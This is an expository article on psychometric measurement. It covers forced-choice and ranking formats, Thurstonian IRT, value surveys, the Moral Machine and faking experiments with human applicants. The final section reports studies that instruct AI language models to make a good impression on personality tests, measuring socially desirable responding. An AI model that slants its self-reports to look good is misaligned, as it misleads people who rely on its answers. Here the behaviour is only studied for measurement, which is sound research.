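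Thurstonian IRT does not require people to mentally compare every pair of statements. If someone judges each statement separately and then sorts them from best to worst, the ranking still orders the statements by how strongly the person favors each one.

The model works less well when several statements seem to fit a person equally well, as people sometimes report. Frick and colleagues suggest that such a tie could make people search their memories more thoroughly or answer at random. Random answers add noise, but a tie-breaking rule, such as always picking the statement that sounds better, would do more harm because it shifts a person's scores in a consistent direction.

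Blocks that mix positively and negatively keyed statements worked best in the simulations, but they can be harder to answer. To rank "I pay attention to details" against "I change my mood a lot" and "I miss important details", a person has to work out which unflattering description is less accurate. According to Frick and colleagues, some participants in the think-aloud study had difficulty with blocks like this. Simulated people don't have this difficulty, so the advantage of mixed keying may be smaller in practice.

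The extra effort does not seem to put people off. In a second study, Sass and colleagues compared rating questions with blocks of two, three, four and five statements and found no difference in how motivated people were to take the test.

A statement's appeal can also depend on the statements around it. "I pay attention to details" may seem a good description next to "I enjoy parties" and a weak one next to "I check everything twice". Thurstonian IRT gives each statement one average strength and one loading, regardless of which statements appear with it. Frick and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin and Brown on how these numbers change when testers put the same statements into different blocks. A tester who takes the numbers from a trial with rating questions would miss these changes and could misjudge people's traits even if everyone answered honestly.

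## Surveys that rank, rate or compare values

Personality testers mostly regard ipsative scores as a problem to solve, but many researchers who study values produce them on purpose. They collect ratings and then remove the information about how high each person's ratings are overall, because they think people act on their priorities. Others object that people can hold several values equally, or all of them strongly.

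### The case for priorities

The psychologist Milton Rokeach published the best-known ranking task in 1967. It has two lists of 18 values, one of goals in life, such as freedom, and one of ways of behaving, such as honesty. People put each list in order of importance. Ranking 18 values shows which value a person puts higher in each of the 153 possible pairs, and the ranks add up to 171 for everyone. Jacoby (2011) recounts in *Measuring Value Choices* that people gave similar rankings when they repeated the task, and that the rankings varied with their social and political background. Researchers have usually taken this as evidence that people really have such an order of values.

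Schwartz considered Rokeach's lists too long and too abstract for the European Social Survey, and noted that they leave out tradition and power. But he agrees that the order of a person's values matters most, because an action usually serves some values at the expense of others. For example, people who value stimulation, hedonism and self-direction are more ready to adopt new practices, such as using the internet, than people who value conformity, tradition and security. On this view, someone who cares a lot about both stimulation and tradition may be no quicker to try something new than someone who cares little about either.

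Under Clemans's condition, this argument holds for an action if the weights of all the values behind it add up to zero, because levels are then irrelevant. Trying new technology may come close, with three values on each side. Giving up a free evening to help a neighbour does not, because benevolence and perhaps conformity count in favour of it, while most of what the person gives up is time and effort, which are not on the list of values. A person who holds every value more strongly might well be readier to help, even if their priorities are the same as everyone else's.

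Priorities also depend on which alternatives people compare. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short set of questions in which people choose among goals for their country. Those who favour order and stable prices count as materialists, and those who favour free speech and a greater say in government count as postmaterialists. Schwartz cites a 1999 study in which Clarke and others replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", which substantially changed the number of people in each group. More people counted as materialists with the jobs option when unemployment was high, and with the prices option when inflation was high. A person's choice can therefore change with economic conditions even if their underlying values stay the same.

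### What centring removes

Schwartz's correction, which researchers call *centring*, subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. It gives Ana and Ben identical scores even if Ana really cares more about every value, so centred ratings have the same limit as forced choices. Centring can also reverse a comparison between two people. The example below returns to Ana and Cara, assuming that their ratings show exactly what they feel.

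| | Security | Freedom | Tradition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, ratings | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Cara, ratings | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cara, centred | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.7 | 0 |

After centring, Cara scores 2.7 points higher than Ana on tradition, although Ana rated tradition one point higher than Cara did. Counting their choices earlier reversed their order in the same way.

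GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups, and for relating single values to other variables, because centring puts everyone on the same scale. These scores let us compare priorities, so we can conclude that tradition ranks higher among Cara's values than among Ana's, but not that Cara cares about tradition more than Ana does.

Schwartz describes another correction, which researchers use more often. They leave the ratings as they are and add each person's average rating to the analysis as a control variable. The results for single values then also describe relative importance. One advantage is that researchers can check whether the average itself predicts anything.

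Neither correction changes how far apart a person's ratings are. Schwartz assumes that people with widely spread ratings really do distinguish more sharply between their values, but a habit of using the ends of the scale would also spread the ratings out. Using either correction also means assuming that differences in people's average ratings come from habit. Ratings alone can't confirm either assumption.

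### What parents want in a child

As an experiment, interviewers for the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked one random group of adults to rank 13 qualities of a child and another to rate them. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that the two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but implied different underlying values.

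*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives figures for parents. In the ranking version, 655 parents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the worst of those. In the rating version, 318 parents judged each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Some of the results:

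| Quality | Among the three most desirable | "Extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 66% | 66% |
| Has good sense and sound judgement | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Is neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Is a good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a child should | 3% | 25% |

The average ranks and average ratings of the 13 qualities correlated at 0.97. But a quarter of parents gave the top rating to qualities that hardly anyone ranked in the top three. On average, parents rated between four and five qualities as extremely important, while the ranking task allowed only three. A researcher with only the rankings could easily conclude that parents in 1980 cared little about cleanliness.

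The two methods also gave different results for which qualities go together. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively. They fell into two groups: self-direction, which includes curiosity and good judgement, and conformity, which includes obedience and good manners. The correlation between the two groups was 0.68, so parents who valued one tended to value the other. In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single dimension.

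Some of that opposition comes from the format. When a researcher fits a model with one underlying dimension to rankings, the loadings have to add up to zero, so some qualities must be on the negative side. The way the qualities divide is still informative, and it made sense that obedience and curiosity were on opposite sides. But rankings could not have shown that some parents value both obedience and curiosity more than other parents do.

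*The Measurement of Values for Children* favours another explanation, that some parents rate everything highly out of habit, which creates positive correlations. To remove the effect of this habit, the researchers calculated a weighted difference between the ratings of the two groups of qualities. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 27% of the variation in this measure, and 44% in the version based on rankings.

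This is good evidence that ranking is the better way to measure whether parents favour self-direction over conformity. It is weaker evidence that the tendency to rate everything highly is only a habit, because the researchers fixed the effects of education and income on that tendency at zero in their model instead of estimating them.

In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin reanalysed the 1980 data and found that the ratings resembled the rankings once they removed people who had rated everything much the same. Those people may have been careless, or they may have thought that honesty, obedience and good judgement were about equally important. In the second case, the researchers removed the people whose values a ranking would misrepresent.

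### People without a clear order

Jacoby doubts that most people have a complete ranking of values in their heads. Some are ambivalent because they care deeply about two values that conflict. Others are indifferent and have little preference for one value over another. Both groups will still produce a ranking if a survey requires one.

To find out how common this is, Jacoby used an October 2006 survey of American adults. Respondents saw freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality in ten sets of three, and picked the most and least important in each set. Every pair appeared three times, so Jacoby could check whether people repeated their choices.

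Of the 812 people who completed the task, 83.5% gave the same answer all three times for at least five of the ten pairs, but nobody did so for all ten. People answering at random would have been consistent on two or three pairs on average. About 70% of people made choices that formed a complete order. The others' choices contained at least one circle, such as preferring freedom to equality, equality to morality and morality to freedom. In an earlier survey with similar values, almost 88% of people's choices formed a complete order.

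After the November election, 652 people also ranked the five values directly. For the typical person, the ranking correlated at 0.70 with the order implied by their earlier choices. For 12% the correlation was negative, and six people had almost reversed their order. Jacoby thinks this was mostly measurement error, since few people are likely to have changed their values that much in a few weeks.

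Most people therefore seem to have priorities among these five values, although often rough ones. The direct rankings explained 35% of the variation in which party people identified with, compared with 23% for the scores from the sets of three. But a ranking from someone who would give a different order next month looks as definite as one from someone with firm priorities.

The problem is likely to be worse with longer lists. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had people both rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge how acceptable 74 behaviours were. The researchers picked out 18 pairs of a value and an attitude that ought to be related, and looked at how well the importance of honesty predicted people's judgements of 18 dishonest behaviours.

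Across these 36 relationships, ratings were more valid than rankings. Maio and colleagues then divided the participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to be more valid in the groups that had differentiated little or moderately between values, as we would expect if ranking made these people invent an order among values they held about equally.

The result weakens the view that only priorities matter, but it does not show that levels matter too. Ratings may have predicted better because they allow ties, because they contain information about level, or because the other questions also used rating scales and people's habits in using those scales affected both sets of answers. The result also does not contradict the experiment on parents. Ranking 42 values is much harder than picking the best and worst of 13 qualities, and the parents' rankings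 were used to predict a contrast between two kinds of value, which is what rankings measure best.

Earlier comparisons using Rokeach's lists were similarly mixed. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, rankings were slightly more stable over time and ratings predicted other things slightly better. By one estimate, ranking took three times as long as rating.

### Picking the best and the worst

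Surveys can avoid long rankings by asking people to pick the most and least important values from each of several small sets. For *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere gave 404 people in Western Australia 11 such sets. Another 202 people rated the values in Schwartz's older survey. A value's best-worst score is the number of times a person picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important, divided by the number of times it appears.

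Both groups put benevolence first and power last. The ratings hardly distinguished the values in between. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36, while their best-worst scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. The best-worst scores also reproduced Schwartz's circle better, with the order of the values correlating with the theory at 0.99, compared with 0.73 for uncorrected ratings. People finished the version of the survey with the best-worst questions 12 minutes faster.

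The researchers then looked at how often people engaged in 20 behaviours, two for each value. Uncorrected ratings produced 86 statistically significant correlations between values and behaviours that belonged to other values, probably because people who rated one value highly rated most of them highly. Best-worst scores produced 28 such correlations, and ratings corrected for each person's average produced 20. Best-worst scores therefore did much better than uncorrected ratings on this test, and about as well as corrected ones.

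Lee and colleagues point out that centring ratings may remove true differences between people, and they regard it as an advantage that best-worst scores don't need centring. But best-worst scores leave out those differences from the start, because one value gains a point and another loses one in every set, so each person's scores add up to zero. Their ten reported averages add up to −0.01, which is zero apart from rounding.

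In a larger study, *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to a newer version of the theory with 19 values. They used samples of 784, 439 and 383 people. Their results supported the circle and an additional value, animal welfare. In the third sample, they compared the best-worst scores with ratings and with behaviours that express the values, and found that people's answers were reliable when they took the survey again.

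Schwartz's theory is about the relative importance of values, but researchers had tested it with questionnaires in which people rated values separately. Nobody had checked whether the centred ratings matched explicit comparisons until Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015) did so in *On the relative importance of personal values*. They gave people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel both a rating questionnaire and a computerised task comparing values in pairs. Schwartz's structure appeared with both methods.

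These studies support using centred ratings instead of comparisons, at least in research on how values relate to each other. They can't show whether either method measures how much people care overall. The circle describes which values compete and which go together, and a researcher can recover it from people's profiles alone.

### A value questionnaire scored with Thurstonian IRT

Researchers have also tried to use statistical models to estimate how strongly a person holds each value from their choices between values. Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017) did this for a questionnaire about work in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*. The questionnaire uses a theory by the psychologist Clare Graves that distinguishes seven systems of values, including Preserving (tradition) and Harmonizing (getting on with others).

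The questionnaire has 20 blocks of seven statements. One begins "I love tasks where I…", and people rank seven endings, such as carrying on traditions or working closely with others. Ten blocks have positive openings, and the other ten have negative openings such as "I hate". Ranking seven statements compares 21 pairs, so the full questionnaire gives 420 comparisons. People took about half an hour on average to complete it.

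Merk and colleagues applied Thurstonian IRT to the answers of 1,217 professionals and students, and compared the results with counted scores.

| | Counted scores | Scores from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the seven value systems | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Standard deviation of people's average score | 0.03 | 0.26 |

They concluded that the model had largely freed the scores from ipsativity, so that users could compare people. However, the second row adds little to the first, because if seven standardised scores correlate at −0.09 on average, people's averages must have a standard deviation of 0.26. Nor do differences in these averages show that people with high averages really care more. To show that, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of how much each person cares overall.

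Their reliability estimates ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, but these came from simulations that assume people choose as the fitted model predicts. By Clemans's formula, scores for seven values that correlate at −0.09 could reach a reliability of 0.93 without any information about level. When 72 students retook the test about 15 weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.83 on average with their first ones, but a stable profile would be enough to produce this correlation.

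Other results suggest that the questionnaire does measure real priorities. Among 402 employees, people in research and development scored highest on Understanding, salespeople on Achieving and personnel staff on Harmonizing, as predicted. Among 102 students, most of the value systems correlated with similar values in Schwartz's survey, with coefficients of up to 0.57, though Preserving did not.

The negative openings do not solve the problem of level, because all seven statements in a block point the same way. With "I love", a choice depends on *λ*ᵢ*η*₁ − *λ*ₖ*η*₂. "I hate" only reverses this difference, to *λ*ₖ*η*₂ − *λ*ᵢ*η*₁. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that same-keyed blocks are not ideal for finding people's true standing, but they avoided mixed blocks because these would have needed neutral openings and been harder to answer.

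### Could a better test reveal how much people care?

None of these studies compared estimated levels of values with known ones, so the best available answer has to be inferred from the simulations and from what surveys show about values.

The most effective design would use mixed-keyed blocks, but surveys of values contain few statements suited to them. All 21 descriptions in the European Social Survey are positively worded. They are easy to reverse, but the reversed versions are not equally attractive. "Helping the people around her matters little to her" sounds bad to nearly everyone, while "Being rich matters little to her" may sound admirable. This fits GESIS's averages, in which people rated their resemblance to someone who wants to help others at 4.84 out of 6, and to someone who wants to be rich at 3.10.

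In principle, reversing some of the statements for one value would be enough to determine the level of every value. Suppose some blocks pair helping with wanting to be rich, and others pair it with not caring about riches. The first kind measures the difference between benevolence and power, and the second measures their sum, so together they determine the level of both. Ordinary same-keyed pairs can then determine the levels of security, freedom and the other values by comparing them with benevolence.

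Under this plan, however, every level would depend on the statements about riches. If people reject those statements because they sound greedy, not because they care little about wealth, the error would spread to their scores on all the other values. The simulations also suggest that a few mixed-keyed pairs are not enough.

One advantage of values over personality traits is that two values can correlate negatively, which helps same-keyed pairs, without either being unattractive. For example, a test designer could pair tradition with stimulation, which correlate at −0.36 in GESIS's model of the German ratings, without making the better answer obvious.

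Most of the other correlations are less helpful. Across all ten values, the average in that model is 0.32. If that average is accurate, Clemans's formula implies that scores without any information about level would correlate at only about 0.78 with complete ones, so a good deal of information would be lost. If habits in using the rating scale have inflated the average, less would be lost, but nobody can tell from the ratings whether they have.

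Low loadings are another obstacle. GESIS's reliabilities for two-question values range from 0.40 to 0.72, which implies loadings of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 if both questions measure the value equally well. Bürkner's rough guide for same-keyed pairs was an average loading of 0.8, as well as 90 graded pairs. New statements could have higher loadings, but they would probably be more repetitive and cover less of each value. Recovering levels from choices seems infeasible for surveys with room for only 21 short questions.

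### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

Even a test that measured how strongly people hold each value could miss cases where they have no preference. In the Moral Machine, for example, an online experiment with millions of participants, people saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The results, published in 2018, suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status.

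In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the format had created much of this apparent wish for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. They randomly assigned people to receive either only these two options or also a third, that the car should treat both groups equally.

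When people had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. In Thurstone's model, a share of 87.7% puts the two options about 1.2 standard deviations apart, which looks like a strong preference. However, a slight leaning that most people share, or a common rule for breaking ties, can produce the same lopsided result as a strong conviction.

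Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording in their reply to Bigman and Gray. The first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, though the third could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had tested 843 Americans with a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high on many, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

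Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who adjusted sliders after making their choices. One slider ran from saving the young to saving the old, and the midpoint meant no preference. For four of the nine distinctions, the most common answer was that cars should favour one side. These answers favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally. For four others, including gender and fitness, where the original choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common answer was no preference.

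People's slider answers clearly contradicted their choices on social status. Their choices had favoured those of high status, but the most common slider answer was to treat people equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

The slider evidence is useful because it does not depend on the word "kill", but each slider started near the preference that the researchers had estimated from the person's earlier choices, not at the midpoint. People who left a slider near its starting position would therefore have seemed to confirm those choices. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at sliders that people had moved, which reduces the problem. But people may still have moved them less far than they would have from a neutral start.

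The disagreement over age remains. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users most often favoured the young. The samples, wording and tasks all differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Awad and colleagues point out that Moral Machine users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because every scenario contained at least one other difference. If millions had done so, the average preference about age would have been zero. But an average of zero could also mean that half the users strongly favoured the young and half the old.

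People who choose equal treatment aren't necessarily indifferent, either. A person might care more about saving a child and still think that a car should not take age into account. Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways and proposed asking about impartiality instead. A neutral option therefore needs careful wording, and surveys may need separate options for "I don't mind which" and "this should not count."

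Neutral options also change the results when researchers put such questions to AI language models. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), 24 models compared 16 values in the abstract and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers left these answers out and ranked the values from the remaining choices. This ranking predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better than a ranking based on forced answers to the abstract questions. For one version of Llama 3.1, the correlation between the abstract and dilemma rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also had neutral options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices were left to produce a stable ranking.

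## Experiments in which people are told to fake

Most people in the studies so far had little reason to misreport. Psychologists run experiments on faking to see how well the formats work when people do have a reason. Participants usually answer a personality test honestly and then answer it again as if they badly wanted a job.

Desirability matching should make faking harder in a forced-choice test. Here are two pairs of statements from a test that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built for *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*:

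- "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure"
- "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily"

On a desirability scale from 1 to 9, both statements in the first pair score 9.00 and both in the second score 8.07, so a person who is faking has no better-looking answer to choose.

That doesn't guarantee an honest answer, though. Some fakers will answer truthfully instead, but others may pick at random. Average scores won't rise in either case, but an employer learns nothing about the applicant from random answers.

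### Lower scores and the right order

Researchers therefore measure resistance to faking in two ways. *Score inflation* is the rise in the average score when people fake, in standard deviations of the honest scores. The correlation between people's honest and faked scores shows how well a test preserves their order. Three invented applicants show how the two measures can disagree:

| | Honest score | Faked ratings | Faked forced choices |
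|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Applicant B | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Applicant C | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Faking raises the average score by 2 with ratings and by only 1 with forced choices. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 1.5, forced choice works better, because nobody's honest score is that high but two applicants exceed 1.5 by faking their ratings. But an employer filling only one job would hire the right person using the ratings and the wrong one using the forced choices.

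A 2019 experiment with 180 psychology students in Spain found something similar in real answers. The students took a test of five broad traits in both formats, then again three weeks later as if applying to be a human resources assistant. The median inflation was 0.87 for ratings and 0.62 for forced choices, but the median correlation between honest and faked scores was almost the same (0.48 and 0.49).

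With a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the honest average, faking raised the share of students who passed by 18 percentage points on the rating test but by only 2 on the forced-choice test. However, many of the students who passed the forced-choice test while faking had not passed it when they answered honestly, so an employer who looked only at the pass rate would have wrongly thought the test had worked.

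This experiment could not show whether the format itself caused the poor result, because the statements in each block were not equally desirable and the forced-choice scores were less reliable than the ratings, which lowers any correlation. *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (Schulte, Kaup and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2006 experiment by Heggestad and others found no consistent advantage for forced choice in preserving people's rank order, but that it used ipsative scoring and collected the honest scores only with ratings, which favoured the ratings. A 2005 experiment by Christiansen and others did find that forced choices preserved more of the honest differences between people.

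### Project managers for a day

Schulte and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They tested 573 people, two-thirds of them students, on four traits. They randomly assigned 290 people to rate 42 statements on a seven-point scale. The other 283 answered 119 graded pairs made from the same statements, each with nine answer options.

After answering honestly, everyone read an advertisement for a project manager that asked for all four traits. They then retook the test, trying to maximise their chances of getting the job. The four "best" applicants won €50 each. Both groups later reported faking to about the same extent.

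| | Inflation, ratings | Inflation, graded pairs | Honest–faked correlation, ratings | Honest–faked correlation, graded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 2.67 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.11 | 2.04 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

For three of the four traits, graded pairs reduced inflation but also preserved the honest order less well. For agreeableness, which people considered least important for the job, neither difference between the formats was statistically clear.

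In both formats, faked scores were only weakly related to honest scores. Even the highest correlation, 0.39, means that honest scores explained only about 15% of the variation in faked scores. The faked scores from graded pairs had reliabilities of at least 0.93, so unreliable measurement can't be the reason. Those scores consistently measured something, but mostly not the trait that honest answers measure.

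In the graded pairs, the average correlation between two traits rose from 0.31 in the honest answers to 0.71 in the faked ones, compared with a rise from 0.24 to 0.40 in the ratings. This suggests that people who faked one trait successfully in the graded pairs tended to fake all of them successfully. Their faked conscientiousness scores even correlated more strongly with their honest agreeableness scores (0.29) than with their honest conscientiousness scores (0.18).

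### How faking can backfire

Among the people who said they had faked the most, those who scored higher when answering honestly tended to score lower when faking on three of the four traits in the graded pairs. With ratings, strong faking weakened the link between honest and faked scores but did not generally reverse it.

Schulte and colleagues suspect that this happens because every change in favour of one statement counts against another. Suppose an applicant is extremely conscientious and fairly calm. When she answers honestly, she strongly prefers most statements about conscientiousness to those about staying calm. If she tries to look good on everything, she moves these answers towards the middle, which makes her look calmer but less conscientious. An applicant who isn't conscientious has no strong preference for those statements to weaken, so she doesn't lose points in this way.

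This would explain how one feature of the format can both reduce inflation and spoil the order of people's scores. Having to give something up holds down the average score, but it lowers some people's scores more than others', and fakers can't easily predict by how much. The explanation is still a guess, because the experiment did not record how people chose their answers.

The faking in these experiments was also unusually strong. Everyone was told to fake, and the inflation was many times the average of 0.06 that *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* reports for forced-choice tests. In the experiment in Spain, among students who said they had faked only a little, honest scores still predicted applicant scores well in both formats. Faking may therefore change the order of people's scores much less when most applicants exaggerate only slightly.

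### Matching against mixed keying

Matching statements on desirability did work for individual questions. Schulte and colleagues asked participants how desirable each statement was for a project manager. The gap in desirability within each pair correlated at 0.94 with how far the average answer moved when people faked. When two statements were equally desirable, the average answer hardly moved.

Nearly all the pairs that moved most were mixed-keyed, which fits the warning by Bürkner and colleagues about such blocks. This creates a conflict for test designers, because the blocks that best measure a person's level are also the easiest to fake.

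Schulte and colleagues also scored the test without the obvious pairs, using only the 71 same-keyed pairs and then only the 50 best-matched ones. Neither version resisted faking better than the full test. They think this is because the statistical model already gives little weight to questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

This is weaker evidence against matching than it seems. Nobody took the shorter tests separately, so people had also seen all the obvious pairs. The "matched" pairs could still differ by up to 1.17 points on a seven-point desirability scale, which may be enough for a determined faker to notice.

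Another experiment tested the conflict directly, using four forced-choice tests built from the same 60 statements about six traits, each arranged in 20 blocks of three. About 2,100 people honestly answered one of these tests and a rating version. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job, which they had to name and describe.

| Version | Mixed-keyed blocks | Average desirability gap within a block (five-point scale) | Inflation | Correlation with honest ratings |
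|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | – |

(The inflation figures and correlations are averages across the six traits, corrected for unreliability.)

Version 1 was the hardest to fake but the worst measure of the traits when people answered honestly. For example, emotionality and honesty-humility correlated at 0.36 in this version but 0.06 in the ratings. Version 4 agreed well with the ratings but was easier to fake than the ratings were, probably because putting a flattering statement next to an unflattering one makes the better answer more obvious.

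Versions 2 and 3 offered a reasonable compromise. Version 2 had only three more mixed-keyed blocks than version 1 and almost the same desirability gap, but agreed much better with the ratings. The researchers recommend making up to about 30% of the blocks mixed-keyed, and combining moderately attractive statements with moderately unattractive ones instead of very attractive ones with very unattractive ones.

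They also found that forced choice could preserve people's rank order better than ratings. The average correlation between honest and faked scores was 0.81 for version 1, 0.72 for ratings and 0.71 for version 4. This seems to contradict Schulte and colleagues, but people faked much less in this experiment, inflating their ratings by 0.47, compared with about 2.2 in Schulte and colleagues' experiment.

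The correction for unreliability shows how well the format would preserve the order if the scores contained no noise, but employers have to use the noisy scores. The forced-choice versions had reliabilities of around 0.7, compared with 0.84 for the ratings. Without the correction, the correlation would be roughly 0.57 for version 1 and 0.60 for the ratings. A forced-choice test would need to be longer for its advantage to lead to better decisions.

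### Desirable for which job, and to whom?

Two statements can be equally desirable in general and still differ in value to a particular employer. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both score 8.07 for desirability, but an applicant for a sales job can guess which one matters more. In *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, 436 people judged which answers an ideal applicant would give. They agreed slightly even on blocks whose statements were most closely matched for desirability, and agreed more as the matching got worse. The answers they considered desirable also differed between jobs, even in closely matched blocks.

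Fakers seem to use this knowledge. In *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) gave 652 American workers a test of 15 work-related traits. Some rated statements, while others chose one statement from each of 100 pairs. A computer selected the pairs during the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the desirability of the two statements could differ by up to 0.10 under a strict rule and up to 0.20 under a relaxed one.

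When people were told to act like an ideal employee, average inflation was 0.81 for ratings, 0.28 for forced choice with relaxed matching and 0.27 for forced choice with strict matching. But the low forced-choice averages combine large changes in opposite directions. Under strict matching, cooperativeness rose by 0.76 and ambition by 0.69, while sensitivity to other people's feelings fell by 0.21. With ratings, every trait rose. Forced choice made people claim less of some good qualities so they could claim more of others that looked more useful at work.

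Employers who want to measure cooperativeness or ambition have a problem, because those are the traits that people fake. Huber and colleagues suggest adding traits that look relevant but don't count towards the decision, so that applicants spend some of their effort faking those instead. They also suggest selecting people on traits that predict performance but that people fake less.

Applicants may also disagree about what the employer wants. *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) reviews several reasons. Some people are better than others at working out what a selection procedure rewards. Perceptions also vary with gender and culture, although the cultural differences are smaller than one might expect. In one study, students imagined applying for a psychology degree. Psychology students understated their neuroticism, while students of other subjects overstated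 theirs.

Such disagreements make low inflation even harder to interpret. If half the fakers choose the sociable statement in a pair and the other half choose the hard-working one, the average answer may not change. The applicants' rankings on both traits will still change, depending on what each thought the employer wanted.

One alternative is to keep using ratings and estimate how much each person has faked. Kleinbub and Seitz examine a model that gives every answer option a desirability value, based on a separate group's judgements, and then separates a person's tendency to choose desirable options from their traits. The most desirable answer may not be the highest rating, since "strongly agree" can seem excessive.

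In simulations, the model still recovered people's traits well when they disagreed about how desirable the statements were, as long as each person faked in line with their own views. It did worse when people's faking did not follow from how desirable they found each statement. Unlike forced choice, this approach keeps the extra information in ratings, but it depends on a good description of how people fake.

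### Predicting performance from faked answers

Huber and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted anything useful. Before the personality test, participants had reported their grades, highest degree, and helpful and harmful behaviour at work. They had also taken a test on handling emotional situations, in which they had to pick the most effective response.

A separate group had a milder reason to fake. They could win one of ten $10 bonuses if they qualified for a second part of the study, which supposedly required traits that employers want. The instructions warned them that false answers could disqualify them. Together, the bonus and the warning raised scores by only 0.13 on the ratings and even less on the forced choices.

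| Average correlation with the outcomes | Ratings | Relaxed matching | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With the bonus | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Instructed to fake | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Honest, without the general factor | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Instructed to fake, without the general factor | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

When people faked, forced choice predicted no better than ratings, though it should have if resisting faking protected a test's usefulness. The differences between the formats were not statistically significant. Faked ratings predicted as well as honest ones, even though they measured something else, correlating at only 0.32 on average with the same people's honest ratings.

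The last two rows of the table suggest an explanation. The *general factor*, the tendency of all of a person's scores to be high or low together, accounted for 36% of the variation in honest ratings and 61% in faked ones. When the researchers removed its influence, the faked ratings predicted almost nothing. Huber and colleagues think that people who know what makes a good employee can fake a better profile, and that this knowledge also helps them at work.

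In a summary by HumRRO, the research organisation that employs Huber, Huber warns that this is a problem for a company that wants conscientious employees, not just people who know how to appear conscientious. It matters less for a company that only wants good performance.

The general factor was much smaller in the forced choices, at 19% to 22% even when people faked. They may have faked less successfully, but a test that measures people's overall level badly would also produce a small general factor, whether or not anyone faked. The evidence on prediction is also limited, because most outcomes were self-reported and the averages cover only the 23 of 120 trait-outcome pairs that were related at 0.10 or more across all conditions.

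### Language models with instructions to fake

Researchers also use personality tests to describe how AI language models tend to respond. The models may give socially approved answers, as people do. For this reason, Li, Shi and colleagues tried forced choice on six models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. Okada and colleagues also matched the statements closely and measured how much the models could fake.

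Researchers tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people whose scores on five broad traits the researchers had set in advance. It rated 60 statements individually and also compared them in 30 pairs, using a scale to show how much better one statement fit than the other. It did both tasks first with instructions to be honest and then with instructions to make a really good impression.

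GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable the statements were. Their ratings of 100 trait words correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The statements in each pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

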